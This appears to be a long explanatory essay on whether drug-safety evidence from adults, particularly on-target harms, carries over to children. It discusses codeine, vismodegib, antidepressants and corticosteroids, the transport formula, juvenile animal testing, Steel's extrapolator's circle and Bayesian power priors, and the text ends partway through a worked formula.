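Researchers have to classify each harm separately. Evidence that torcetrapib raised blood pressure through a molecule other than its target does not explain all the extra deaths in its main trial. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that an off-target effect was probably not large enough to both cause the deaths and cancel the benefit expected from better cholesterol levels. Much of that expected benefit may never have existed.

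### Why Type A does not mean on-target

Few harms have been studied this much. A shortcut for the rest, roughly the one Gamalo and colleagues use, is to treat exaggerated reactions (which pharmacologists call Type A, for "augmented") as on-target and "bizarre" ones (Type B) as off-target. Type A reactions are usually predictable, common and related to dose, while Type B reactions, such as allergies, are usually unpredictable and rare but more often fatal.

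The shortcut fails because each of the two types combines several properties that can occur separately. A paracetamol overdose damages the liver in a predictable, dose-related way, but the damage comes from a toxic substance that the body makes from the drug and is unrelated to how the drug relieves pain. Gamalo and colleagues describe off-target events as having no clear relation to dose, but they also list overdoses and drug interactions that raise exposure among the situations where off-target binding matters.

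On-target harms can also be unexpected. Doctors had used statins for many years before trials revealed the diabetes risk. On-target harms can be severe, too. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London were given an experimental antibody, TGN1412, which was designed to stimulate certain immune cells. It stimulated them far more strongly than animal tests had suggested, and all six volunteers became critically ill.

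The often-quoted figure that about 80% of adverse reactions are Type A therefore doesn't measure how many are on-target. The proportion that are Type A may also differ in a given set of patients. *Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in a Pediatric Population* (López-Valverde, Domènech and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 suspected reactions that staff at a Spanish hospital had reported in children over 11 years, and classified 57 of them (55%) as Type B.

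This does not mean that most reactions in children are Type B. The hospital relied on staff to notice reactions and report them voluntarily, and the reporting system prioritizes serious reactions, previously unreported ones, and those involving new drugs. A nurse who sees a child become drowsy on a drug known to cause drowsiness therefore has little reason to report it. Staff reported about nine reactions in children a year. López-Valverde and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 10% of children in hospital had a reaction, which would mean around 200 a year among the 2,000 admissions they describe.

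Uneven reporting can greatly distort the share of each reaction type in a database. Suppose that 1,000 reactions occur, 800 Type A and 200 Type B, and that staff report 1% of the Type A reactions and 5% of the Type B ones. The database will contain 8 Type A and 10 Type B reactions, so Type B will make up 56% of its entries, even though it made up 20% of the reactions that occurred.

Controlled trials have a similar problem, because more testing detects more cases. Among the trials that Reith and colleagues pooled, the high-intensity trials recorded new diabetes in 3.5% of placebo participants each year, compared with 1.2% in the others, mainly because the high-intensity trials measured long-term blood sugar in far more participants.

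### Dose, timing and susceptibility

Jeffrey Aronson, the lead author of the paper on mechanistic evidence discussed earlier, proposed an alternative to the two types with Robin Ferner in 2003. They describe each reaction in three ways:

- **Dose:** whether the harm occurs above the usual range of doses, within it, or below it in unusually sensitive people.
- **Timing:** whether it can happen at any point in treatment or mainly at a certain stage, such as after the first dose or after years of use.
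- **Susceptibility:** who is at higher risk, for example because of age, sex, genes, another illness or another medicine.

One advantage is that allergic reactions no longer have to be classed as unrelated to dose. They can occur at doses far too small to affect most people and still depend on dose in people who are allergic.

For the statin risk, the description would be that diabetes occurs at ordinary doses, that the proportional increase stays similar throughout treatment, and that people who already have high blood sugar are most affected. Reith and colleagues found that about 62% of new cases were among people whose blood sugar was in the top quarter at the start. Someone planning a trial in children could use all of this. For example, they would want to know how many of the children have high blood sugar, a question they would not think to ask from the label "on-target" alone. But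 the scheme does not identify the molecule responsible, so it can't replace evidence about mechanism.

### Whether it matters which molecule was intended

A molecule behaves the same way whether or not a drug's designers meant the drug to act on it, but the on-target rule gives special weight to the molecule they had in mind. The hERG channel, which terfenadine blocks, is a good test of whether intention matters, because harms from blocking it are usually off-target but pharmacologists understand them well.

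Researchers can measure the concentration at which a drug blocks half of the hERG channels in a laboratory dish and compare it with the concentration in patients' blood. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can show a delay in the heart's reset before any dangerous rhythm develops. A trial in 50 children is far too small to reveal a rare rhythm disturbance, but it can show how much the delay grows with exposure to the drug. Inherited variants also provide evidence, since children born with a faulty hERG gene can develop the same kind of disturbance.

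| Harm | Does it come from the intended target? | How well do researchers understand the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding from warfarin | Yes | Well |
| Diabetes from statins | Probably, at least in part | Only in outline |
| Heart rhythm disturbance from terfenadine | No | Well |
| Raised blood pressure from torcetrapib | Almost certainly not | Poorly |

Terfenadine's effect on a child's heart would be easier to predict than a statin's effect on a child's risk of diabetes, although only the diabetes is likely to be on-target. This suggests that the case for applying adult evidence to children rests mainly on knowing the mechanism and how it depends on exposure. On-target status is a rough proxy for that knowledge, because companies usually study the intended target more closely than any other molecule.

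Knowing which molecule a drug acts on is not always enough to predict harm. The heart drug verapamil blocks hERG but rarely causes the dangerous rhythm, because it also blocks calcium channels, which offsets the effect. Researchers who looked only at hERG would overestimate verapamil's danger.

For an on-target harm, evidence that the drug works in a new population is also a check on the first step towards the harm. If a statin lowers cholesterol in children as much as it does in adults, it must be reaching its target and blocking it. For an off-target harm, researchers need a separate measurement, such as an electrocardiogram. But the check applies only to the tissue that produces the benefit. A fall in cholesterol is good evidence that the statin is working in a child's liver, whereas Swerdlow and colleagues think some of the diabetes risk might arise in muscle.

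## Checking that the mechanism acts alike in the new population

Children usually have the molecule through which a drug causes an on-target harm in adults, so there is good reason to expect some version of the harm in them too. The rate is harder to predict, because a child's exposure or response may differ from an adult's, and a child may still need the target to grow. A regulator who wants to use the adult rate has to check for differences like these.

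### A formula for carrying a risk across

Suppose that researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use this example to introduce what they call a transport formula. The researchers estimate the effect at each age in Los Angeles, then average the results according to the ages of New Yorkers. Applied to a drug harm, the formula is:

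Pₙ(y | do(x)) = Σ Pₛ(y | do(x), z) × Pₙ(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the harm, and z is an effect modifier, a characteristic such as age or metabolism that changes the size of an effect. Pₛ and Pₙ are probabilities in the source and new populations. The term do(x) means that researchers give everyone the treatment, as in one arm of a trial, instead of observing people who happened to take it. The formula multiplies the source population's harm rate at each level of z by how common that level is in the new population, then adds the results to get the new population's harm rate.

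Suppose a liver enzyme converts a drug into its active form. Most people convert it slowly, so they have low exposure to the active form and a 1% risk of a certain harm. A few convert it quickly, and their risk is 10%. If 5% of adults are fast converters, the overall adult risk is (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 10%), or 1.45%. If 20% of children are fast converters, the same formula gives 2.8% for them.

| | Risk at low exposure | Risk at high exposure | Share with low and high exposure | Overall risk |
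|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1% | 10% | 95% and 5% | 1.45% |
| Children, according to the formula | 1% | 10% | 80% and 20% | 2.8% |
| Children, if they are more sensitive | 1% | 30% | 80% and 20% | 6.8% |

The formula is right only if fast-converting children have the same 10% risk as fast-converting adults. If their risk is 30%, the true overall rate is 6.8%, more than twice the regulator's estimate from the formula. A trial of 100 children would not reliably reveal the error, because the expected number of cases would be about seven instead of about three.

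Pearl and Bareinboim show this assumption in a diagram of causes and effects, marking each place where the two populations might differ. An analyst who leaves the harm itself unmarked is assuming that people at the same level of the modifier respond alike in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that statistics alone cannot show where the marks belong. The analyst also has to know something about how the populations come to differ.

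The choice of variable to adjust for also matters. In another version of their example, the researchers don't know people's ages and sort them by language skill instead. Skill is related to age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skill may differ in age, and so respond differently. Adjusting for body weight can cause the same problem with medicines. A child and an adult may both weigh 40 kilograms, but the child's organs may be less mature, so adjusting adult data for weight is not enough to make the data apply to children.

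The formula also assumes that the treatment does not change the modifier. Speed of conversion meets this requirement if it is inherited, but the drug's concentration in the blood does not, because it depends on taking the drug. To use concentration, an analyst has to know how often each concentration occurs among children who have taken the drug. Companies therefore often measure concentrations in a small study of children and use adult data for the risk at each concentration.

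Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that populations can differ in how common a modifier is, in how strongly it acts, or in whether a causal step exists at all. The transport formula corrects only for the first difference, and no reweighting will correct for the other two. Khosrowi writes about economics and public policy, but medicines provide clear examples of all three.

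### Exposure: codeine

Codeine is a painkiller and cough medicine that does little until the enzyme CYP2D6 converts it into morphine. Morphine relieves pain and slows breathing by acting on the same receptor, so dangerously slow breathing is an on-target harm. Some people, known as ultra-rapid metabolisers, inherit extra-active versions of the enzyme. According to *Relationship Between Severe Respiratory Depression and Codeine-Containing Antitussives in Children*, such children convert 5 to 30 times more codeine into morphine than normal metabolisers do.

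The FDA (2017) searched its database of reported side effects from 1969 to May 2015 and found 64 cases of severely slowed breathing in children under 18 who had taken codeine. Twenty-four of the children died, 21 of them under 12. They had taken one to 18 doses, with a median of five. Only ten reports gave the child's CYP2D6 type. Seven of those ten children were ultra-rapid metabolisers, and five of the seven died. Blood levels of codeine or morphine were available for 15 children, and in 13 they were above the usual range for treatment.

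These figures don't show how much riskier codeine is for children than for adults. They come from voluntary reports, the search covered only children, and doctors may have been especially likely to genetically test a child who had collapsed after an ordinary dose. The gene variants are inherited, so they should be about as common in adults of the same ancestry. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee, reviewing codeine for pain, accepted that the risk may also apply to adults and recommended that known ultra-rapid metabolisers of any age not take the drug.

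Age seems to matter for two further reasons. In a later review of cough medicines, *Codeine not to be used in children below 12 years*, EMA concluded that younger children convert codeine more variably and unpredictably. It also noted that children who already have breathing problems may be more susceptible. Many of the children at risk were having their tonsils removed because of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The FDA's cases include a child who died after such surgery with blood levels in the normal treatment range.

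So codeine involves both differences in the invented example. Some children have much higher exposure than expected for their dose, and some are probably more sensitive at any given exposure. A company that corrected the adult rate only for conversion speed would still underestimate the danger to a child with sleep apnoea.

In 2017 the FDA added its strongest warning, a contraindication, against using codeine for pain or cough in children under 12. By then the drug had been in use for generations, and in 2014 nearly 1.9 million Americans aged 18 or under received a prescription for a product containing it.

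### A target needed for growth: vismodegib

Vismodegib treats advanced basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, by blocking Smoothened, a protein in the hedgehog pathway. This series of signals controls when cells in an embryo divide and what they become. The pathway is much less active in adults, but hair follicles and taste buds still use it. Adults who take vismodegib commonly lose hair and notice changes in taste.

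Children also use the pathway in their growth plates, the bands of cartilage near the ends of long bones where the bones lengthen. Hedgehog signals keep the cartilage cells dividing and stop them from maturing too soon. If a drug blocks the signals, bone can replace the cartilage early, and the limb stops growing. In *Irreversible growth plate fusions in children with medulloblastoma* (2017), Robinson, Kaste and colleagues reported this in children who had taken vismodegib for medulloblastoma, a brain tumour in which the hedgehog pathway is sometimes overactive. The damage can progress even after treatment ends.

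No adult trial could have measured this risk, because adults' growth plates have closed. The transport formula needs a source rate for each kind of person in the new population, and adult data include no rate for people whose bones are still growing.

An on-target harm can be larger in children because the target plays a role in development. Companies tend to choose targets that adults can do without, at least for a while, and adult trials then confirm that blocking the target is tolerable. But a molecule that an adult barely needs may be essential to a child's bones or brain, so the adult trials don't show that children would tolerate blocking it.

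A better-designed drug may not prevent the harm. Chemists can sometimes remove an off-target harm while keeping the benefit. Fexofenadine, for example, keeps terfenadine's benefit without its effect on the heart. But if the target itself keeps a child's bones growing, a more selective drug will still block it. Lowering the dose may protect the bones but also weaken the treatment. Doctors might accept the damage to growth in a child with a life-threatening tumour, but they can't base that decision on side effects seen in adults.

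### Response at the same exposure: antidepressants

Most modern antidepressants block a protein that clears serotonin, a signalling chemical, from the gaps between nerve cells. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*, a 2006 paper by Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin of the FDA, pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials in about 4,600 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about twice as common with the drugs as with a placebo. No participants died by suicide.

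Stone, Laughren and colleagues did a similar analysis of 372 adult trials with 99,231 participants in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (2009). Among adults taking antidepressants for psychiatric conditions, the effect on suicidality changed direction with age.

| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour, drug compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
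| Under 18 | 1.95 times | 1.28 to 2.98 |
| 18 to 24 | 1.62 times | 0.97 to 2.71 |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 times | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 times | 0.18 to 0.76 |

The figure for children is a ratio of risks and the others are ratios of odds, but the two are nearly the same when an event is uncommon. A trend with age inside the source population is a useful warning. An analyst who had only the average for adults over 25 would have predicted that antidepressants protect children from suicidal thoughts. Seeing that the youngest adults already had worse results than older ones would have made the analyst more cautious.

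Differences in exposure are unlikely to explain a change in direction. Higher exposure might strengthen an effect, but it would not normally turn protection into harm. It seems more likely that younger people respond differently to the same action of the drug.

But researchers dispute the mechanism, so it isn't clear that the harm is on-target. One theory is that the drugs can make young people agitated, or restore their energy, before their mood improves. Another is that treated patients become more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would increase recorded events without increasing the danger. This is a real possibility because the original trials were not designed to measure suicidality carefully.

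Alternatively, the harm may be similar at all ages, but adults may get more benefit to offset it. A drug that relieves depression should reduce suicidal thoughts, even if it causes them in a few people. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) mention that even the antidepressants that work best in adults have doubtful effects in children. If this explanation is right, a regulator could not predict the overall rate of suicidality without first knowing how well the drug works in children. Evidence of efficacy and safety would then have to come from the same trials.

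### Length of treatment: corticosteroids

Corticosteroids, a standard treatment for asthma, can slow children's growth. The effect is small from week to week, so the length of treatment and follow-up matters.

Kelly, Sternberg and colleagues measured it in *Effect of Inhaled Glucocorticoids in Childhood on Adult Height* (2012). Children with asthma joined a trial at ages 5 to 13 and took either budesonide (an inhaled corticosteroid) or a comparison treatment for four to six years. When the researchers measured 943 of them as adults, those who had taken budesonide were on average 1.2 centimetres shorter than those who had taken a placebo.

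Most of the difference appeared in the first two years of treatment, and it did not keep growing. If it built up evenly over those two years, a twelve-week trial would have had to detect a difference of about 1.4 millimetres. Even a two-year trial would not have shown whether the children would catch up later. To find out, researchers had to follow the participants into adulthood.

*ICH guideline S11*, which covers animal and laboratory tests for children's medicines, accepts that brief treatment is less likely to affect growth but warns that it can still do harm at a vulnerable time of organ development. The risk depends on whether treatment overlaps with a sensitive period, and for how long. A twelve-week course, though short for an adult, covers a great deal of a newborn's development.

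### Looking for differences beforehand

A company can look for many of these differences before it gives the drug to a child. It can start with published research on when the body makes the target, in which tissues, and how much. EMA's *ICH guideline S11 on nonclinical safety testing* (2020) recommends such a review, along with a search for any role that the target plays in development. If animals bred without the gene for the target grow abnormally, a drug that blocks the target may affect growth too. The company can also test the drug on tissue from children or young animals.

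Regulators ask the company to combine this information in a weight-of-evidence assessment, in which no single factor is decisive. They give most weight to the age of the youngest patients and to any suspected harm to organs that are still developing. Other factors are the target's role in development, the length of treatment, how selective the drug is, and how much evidence already exists. Regulators and the company use the assessment to decide whether further tests are needed, often a study in juvenile animals. The guideline includes four worked cases.

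| Drug | Intended patients | Main consideration | Further animal or laboratory work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small molecule with well-understood effects | Adolescents, for one month | No sign of harm to an organ that is still developing | No |
| A small molecule that works in a new way | Newborns or infants, long term | Possible effects on developing organs, and little existing evidence | Yes |
| A small molecule whose target is critical for brain development | Children aged 6 and over, long term | Doctors could not manage the possible harm through monitoring | Yes, with extra tests of the nervous system |
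| An antibody that blocks an immune signal | Children over 2, long term | Young monkeys exposed to the drug had a normal immune response | No |

EMA's guideline treats a drug's selectivity as partly reassuring, on the grounds that the harms of a highly selective drug are more likely to come from an exaggerated version of its intended effect, and so can be more predictable. This supports the on-target rule up to a point. But in the same assessment, a target's role in development is a reason for more testing. If a selective drug targets a protein the growing brain needs, the kind of harm might be easy to foresee, but the harm might still be far worse in children than in adults.

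Juvenile animal studies usually use rats. Researchers start dosing when the rat's organs are about as mature as those of the youngest patients, and continue throughout the period when the organ that the drug might harm is developing. Relative to lifespan, this can be much longer than a child's treatment. For a drug that might affect the brain, regulators suggest that a ten-day treatment for children over 2 could justify dosing rats from weaning to maturity. The researchers record survival, weight, food intake, the length of a long bone and the age at puberty, and they examine the organs after death. They often keep some animals alive after treatment to see whether damage heals or appears later.

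Such studies can work well when the target has the same function in both species. In 2008, years before the reports of fused growth plates in children, Kimura, Ng and Curran showed that briefly blocking the hedgehog pathway in young mice caused permanent bone defects. Doctors could learn from this result what to look for in children, but not how many would have the problem or at what dose.

Juvenile animals are much less useful for predicting exposure. According to EMA's guideline, they generally don't show how children of different ages absorb, process and clear a drug. Testing codeine in young rats would probably not have revealed that some children convert it into dangerous amounts of morphine. Finding that out requires blood samples from children, or a model based on what researchers know about children's enzymes.

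*From guideline to practice* (Tavares, Chien and colleagues, 2025) reviews how companies used the guideline in development plans for 127 medicines that EMA's specialists had examined between 2020 and 2023. For 12 medicines, a juvenile animal study was already under way or complete. EMA's advice could still change the plan for the other 115. EMA agreed with the company's proposal for 86 of these. Its review led companies to add a juvenile study for four, change the study design for 12 and drop a planned study for 13.

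EMA was therefore more likely to remove a study than to add one. It usually removed a study because no vulnerable organ had been identified as a concern, or because the organ in question was already mature in the intended patients. By contrast, Tavares and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 97 plans from 2008 to 2010, in which 33% of companies proposed a juvenile study and EMA recommended one in a further 26% of cases. They think the guideline contributed to the change, but acknowledge that scientists had also learned more about how organs mature in different species.

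Two cases show how regulators reason from a drug's target. In the first, a company was developing a drug that blocks Janus kinases, enzymes that pass on signals inside cells. EMA's specialists worried that this would interfere with bone formation, so they asked for a microscopic examination of bone as well as the usual measurement of its length. They also supported tests of behaviour and memory, partly because two similar drugs had affected the nervous system in young animals. In the second, the company had not fully worked out the drug's target, and rats did not seem to respond to the drug as intended. EMA's specialists considered rats relevant only for detecting off-target effects, because on-target harms can't appear in an animal where the drug does not act on its target.

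The review measures agreement between companies and EMA. It did not follow the children who later took the medicines, so it can't show whether the predictions were correct. Several of its authors work for European regulators, and it left out the many plans that EMA had not referred for detailed examination. The figures are good evidence that regulators now consider a target's role in development, but they don't show how often regulators catch a harm like the one from vismodegib by doing so.

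Some specialists would use the adult evidence more sparingly than E11A allows. Aurich and Jacqz-Aigrain (2021), in *Drug Safety in Translational Paediatric Research*, write that researchers can use adult data only as a guide to which harms to look for in children. They screened 3,480 publications for practical advice on drawing up a safety profile for a children's trial and found none, so they wrote a checklist. Its items include what researchers know about exposure and about on-target and off-target responses, separately for adults, other age groups and the children they plan to study.

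### The extrapolator's circle

All of these checks require some knowledge of children. If a company has to study the mechanism in children before it can trust the adult data, it is unclear why it still needs the adult data. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, that people extrapolate because they can learn only a limited amount by studying the new population directly. Yet they seem to need detailed knowledge of that population to justify the extrapolation.

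Steel replies that once researchers have worked out the steps of the mechanism in the source population, they need to compare only the steps where the two populations are likely to differ in a way that matters. He calls this comparative process tracing.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this in mice, and nobody could ethically test it on people. All three species begin to process the poison similarly. Mice then neutralise the product very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. In rats, the product attaches to DNA and leads to a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. He concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

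Steel adds that comparing populations at a late stage of the mechanism can make many earlier comparisons unnecessary. If every route from the drug to the harm passes through one stage, researchers can compare the populations at that stage and ignore earlier differences, since any that matter will show up there. For codeine, the amount of morphine in the blood is nearly such a stage. A researcher who measures it in children doesn't need to study separately how their intestines absorb codeine or how active their enzymes are.

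Howick, Glasziou and Aronson argue that Steel's own example does not escape the circle. To establish that humans process aflatoxin as rats do, scientists had to study humans or human cells, and they think this made the rat studies redundant. Aronson also led the paper on mechanistic evidence discussed earlier, so he does not dismiss mechanisms.

That objection goes too far, because when researchers measure one step in the new population, evidence from elsewhere about the other steps is still useful. The human cells showed that aflatoxin could cause a certain kind of DNA damage, and the evidence that this damage would go on to cause cancer in a living body came from rats. Similarly, measuring morphine in thirty children would show how much exposure they get from a dose of codeine, but researchers would have to learn from a larger population how often that exposure stops a person's breathing.

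The objection is much stronger when the harm itself is the step likely to differ. To find out whether a drug slows children's growth, researchers eventually have to measure growth in children, or at least in growing animals. Once they have those measurements, adult data on the same harm add nothing.

Howick and colleagues' better argument against Steel is that researchers may not know all the steps. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which they believed led to sudden death. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients taking one of two such drugs died of rhythm disturbances or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had some other, unsuspected effect, which researchers would have missed in both populations if they had compared them only on extra heartbeats.

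They also warn that laboratory findings about mechanisms may not hold in patients. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, makes certain liver enzymes more active in the laboratory, and those enzymes break down many steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower male sex hormones, which are steroids, presumably because the body compensated. Some drugs also have opposite effects in different people, such as epilepsy drugs, which can both prevent seizures and cause them.

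How serious these problems are depends on the harm. Pharmacologists understand how codeine slows breathing well enough to say which steps might differ in a child, and they can measure most of them. Steel's method suits that case, as long as researchers also check whether children differ in their sensitivity to morphine once it reaches the brain. Nobody has established the steps between taking antidepressants and suicidality, so researchers have no reliable list of steps to compare. Regulators learned that this risk differed with age by counting events in trials of children and adults.

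The circle is also harder to escape before anyone in the new population has received the treatment. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an observed effect from predicting the effect of something new. People who had eaten food contaminated with aflatoxin already had more liver cancer, and Steel's method helped to settle whether the aflatoxin was responsible. A policymaker who wants to give out mosquito nets where nobody has used them has no such observations, and can't learn from existing statistics whether people will use the nets for fishing.

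Children's medicines fall between these two situations. A new drug may never have been given to a child, but doctors often prescribe older drugs that aren't approved for children. The painkiller tramadol was approved only for adults in the United States, yet nearly 167,000 patients under 18 received it in 2014, according to the FDA. Such use gives researchers observations, but it exposes children to the risk before anyone has assessed it properly. Medicine also has an advantage over social policy, because researchers can often test part of a mechanism in a blood or tissue sample.

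Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms is sometimes good enough to use, especially as a warning. Their example is benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that had proved effective in trials of people aged 18 to 65. When doctors began to prescribe it widely, it killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues argue that doctors should have suspected the danger in advance, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function.

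A mechanism is easier to use as a warning than as reassurance. One important difference, such as a weaker liver or an open growth plate, is enough to make the adult rate untrustworthy. Reassurance requires every step that matters to be similar, including any that researchers have not discovered. Even when two populations share every step, the size of the risk can differ, as in the invented example, where it is 10% in one population and 30% in the other.

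Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that researchers may sometimes be able to extrapolate without tracing the steps. Drawing on experience with related drugs may be an example. Levetiracetam's record in children gave doctors some idea of what brivaracetam would do, without a stage-by-stage comparison with adults. Doctors had no such experience for vismodegib, the first approved drug of its kind.

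## How much weight the adult data should get

A regulator who accepts that adult data are relevant to children still has to decide how much weight to give them. The record of earlier drugs offers some guidance. The regulator can give the adult data a lot of weight if side effects have usually been about as common in children as in adults, but should give them less if the rates have often differed.

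### How often the rates have matched

*A Comparison of Pediatric and Adult Safety Studies* (Liu, Schuette and colleagues, 2019) used FDA reviews and labels from 2007 to 2017 to compare side effect rates in trials of children and trials of adults for ten antipsychotic and antidepressant products. The rates differed significantly in 113 (37%) of the 308 pairs of a product and a side effect, and in 68 of those 113 the side effect was more common in children. Six of the ten products sedated children more often than adults, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

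The record for HIV drugs is similar. American labels for nine of them gave side effect rates for both children and adults, which allowed comparisons for 35 drug and side effect pairs. The rates differed significantly in 13 pairs (also 37%), and in ten of those the rate was higher in children. Rash with efavirenz was 36 percentage points more common in children (95% confidence interval 21 to 51), while headache with abacavir was 12 points less common. Companies had chosen the children's doses to give about the same exposure as in adults, so exposure probably doesn't explain the differences. EMA's refusal to extrapolate safety for HIV drugs, even where it would extrapolate efficacy, therefore looks reasonable.

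Some of the gap may come from how companies counted adverse events. The adult labels generally listed events that investigators blamed on the drug, whereas the children's labels more often listed every event. Children at school or in daycare often get coughs and fevers, and without a comparison group nobody can separate these from the drug's effects. Bad-tasting liquid medicines may also make children vomit when a tablet of the same drug would not. But toddlers can't report a headache or nausea, so the labels may understate some harms in the youngest patients.

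The 37% figure is also an unreliable estimate of the share of side effects that truly differ. At the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of Liu and colleagues' 308 pairs would show a significant difference by chance even if every true rate were the same. Small trials can also miss real differences. The paediatric HIV studies had 129 patients on average and the adult ones 437. At those sizes, a harm that affected 3% of adults and 6% of children would show up as a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The pairs without a significant difference therefore include some with matching rates and some where the trials were too small to detect a difference.

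Between 1997 and 2007, studies in children led to new safety findings for 33 products in the United States. For 12 of them, the findings were psychiatric or neurological effects that were unexpected, or more frequent than adult data had suggested. *Safety monitoring of drugs receiving pediatric marketing exclusivity* (2008) covers 67 drugs whose makers had earned six extra months of market protection by testing them in children. The FDA's paediatric advisers examined the side effects reported over the following year. They had no special concern about 44 of the drugs, which they returned to routine monitoring, and they recommended label changes for 12. Several of the harms that emerged were rare and life-threatening.

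These results are compatible with the Institute of Medicine's finding that most FDA reviews described similar safety profiles in children and adults, because a drug can cause the same side effects in both groups at different rates. The list of side effects seen in adults seems to be a fairly good guide to what researchers should look for in children. Borrowing uses the adult rates, which seem to be a much less reliable guide to how often those side effects will occur in children.

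### Reports from everyday use

In *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, Star, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) searched the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects for unrecognised harms in under-18s. They split the reports into four age groups, used a statistical model to rank combinations of drug, event and age group, and reviewed 472 of them by hand. Product information already described 62% of these well. The reviewers chose 27 for closer study and ended with eight new safety signals, meaning possible harms serious enough to report to regulators.

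Hardly any of the eight depended on children's biology. One involved off-label use of the cough medicine dextromethorphan, and another involved young children who had accidentally swallowed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. Star and colleagues thought the other six could be relevant to adults too. But their method was poorly suited to finding harms specific to children. Half of the combinations on their full list had three reports or fewer, and only 50 of the 472 they reviewed concerned children under two. None of those 50 led to a potential signal, usually because the reports contained too little information or suggested another cause.

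One of their filters selected drug-event combinations that people had reported less often than expected across all ages and that were missing from the drug's label. Of 126 such combinations in children, 13 were potential signals, about twice the proportion among serious events in general. Data from all ages combined, most of them from adults, can therefore hide a problem that is visible in children's reports on their own.

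Giangreco and Tatonetti (2022), in *A database of pediatric drug effects using ATC and MedDRA*, divided childhood more finely. They calculated about 500,000 signals, one for each pairing of a drug with an adverse event reported in childhood, and looked for drug classes whose signals clustered at a particular stage of development. Such a cluster could help researchers notice an effect modifier that changes with age. It can't provide a rate of harm to borrow, because the databases don't record how many children took each drug without being harmed.

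### The missing test of the on-target rule

None of these studies set out to compare on-target with off-target harms, so it seems no one has directly tested the claim that on-target harms carry over better from adults to children.

The HIV drugs act on the virus's enzymes, so nearly all the harm they do to patients is off-target. Their record shows that off-target harms can differ between children and adults at similar exposure, as supporters of the on-target rule would expect, but it includes almost no on-target harms for comparison.

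Psychiatric drugs cause both on-target and off-target harms. Antipsychotics work mainly through dopamine and serotonin receptors, but pharmacologists attribute much of the sedation to histamine receptors, so the difference in sedation, the most striking that Liu and colleagues found, is probably off-target. Movement problems were also more common in adolescents than in adults taking aripiprazole. These come largely from the drug's action on dopamine receptors in another part of the brain, so under the broad definition they are an on-target harm whose rate differs between the two groups.

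The psychiatric drugs and the HIV drugs show the same proportion of differences, 37%. If on-target harms matched much better, one might expect the psychiatric drugs to show fewer. The equal proportions are very weak evidence against the rule, because the proportion depends on trial size and on which side effects the labels happened to list.

A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Pharmacologists could classify each of the 308 pairs as on-target, off-target or unclear without seeing the rates. Statisticians could then divide the children's rate by the adults' rate for each pair and compare the ratios for on-target and off-target harms, leaving out drugs that gave children a different exposure from adults. If the on-target ratios were closer to one than the off-target ratios, an analyst could use the spread of the on-target ratios to decide how much weight to give adult data on such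 harms.

Shi, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a drug's targets helps to predict harms in children, although they compared countries instead of ages. In *A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance*, they tried to predict which serious signals in American children's reports would also appear in Canadian ones. They used 628 combinations of drug, type of harm and period, and scored each model on how well it ranked signals found in both countries above the others, with 1 as a perfect score.

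Adding the drug's chemical structure raised the score from 0.764 to 0.796 for drugs that the model had not seen, but this gain disappeared when the new drugs also had unfamiliar chemical skeletons. Adding the drug's targets and their biological pathways brought negligible further improvement. This is a reason to doubt that knowing a drug's target will improve a prediction without knowing how the target leads to the particular harm. It is not direct evidence against the on-target rule, because Shi and colleagues did not ask which harms came from the intended target.

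### Adult data as a prior

Statisticians who borrow adult data usually use Bayesian methods. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of the children's risk is before the trial. They combine it with the trial's results to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

For a risk *p*, the most convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). It gives each value of *p* a plausibility proportional to

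*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

and its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *r* of *n* children have the harm, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *r*). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). In other words, the analyst adds the number of children harmed to *a* and the number unharmed to *b*. Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and is a common choice for someone who does not want to borrow.

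To borrow from the adult data, the analyst also adds both adult counts to the prior, after multiplying each by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *w* is one-tenth, ten adults count as much as one child. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the probability of the adult results to the power *w*.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 adults (3%) had a harm in trials, and that 2 of 60 children have it. Starting from the uniform prior, the estimated risk in children is

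(1 + 30*w* + 2) ÷ (2 + 1,000*w* + 60)

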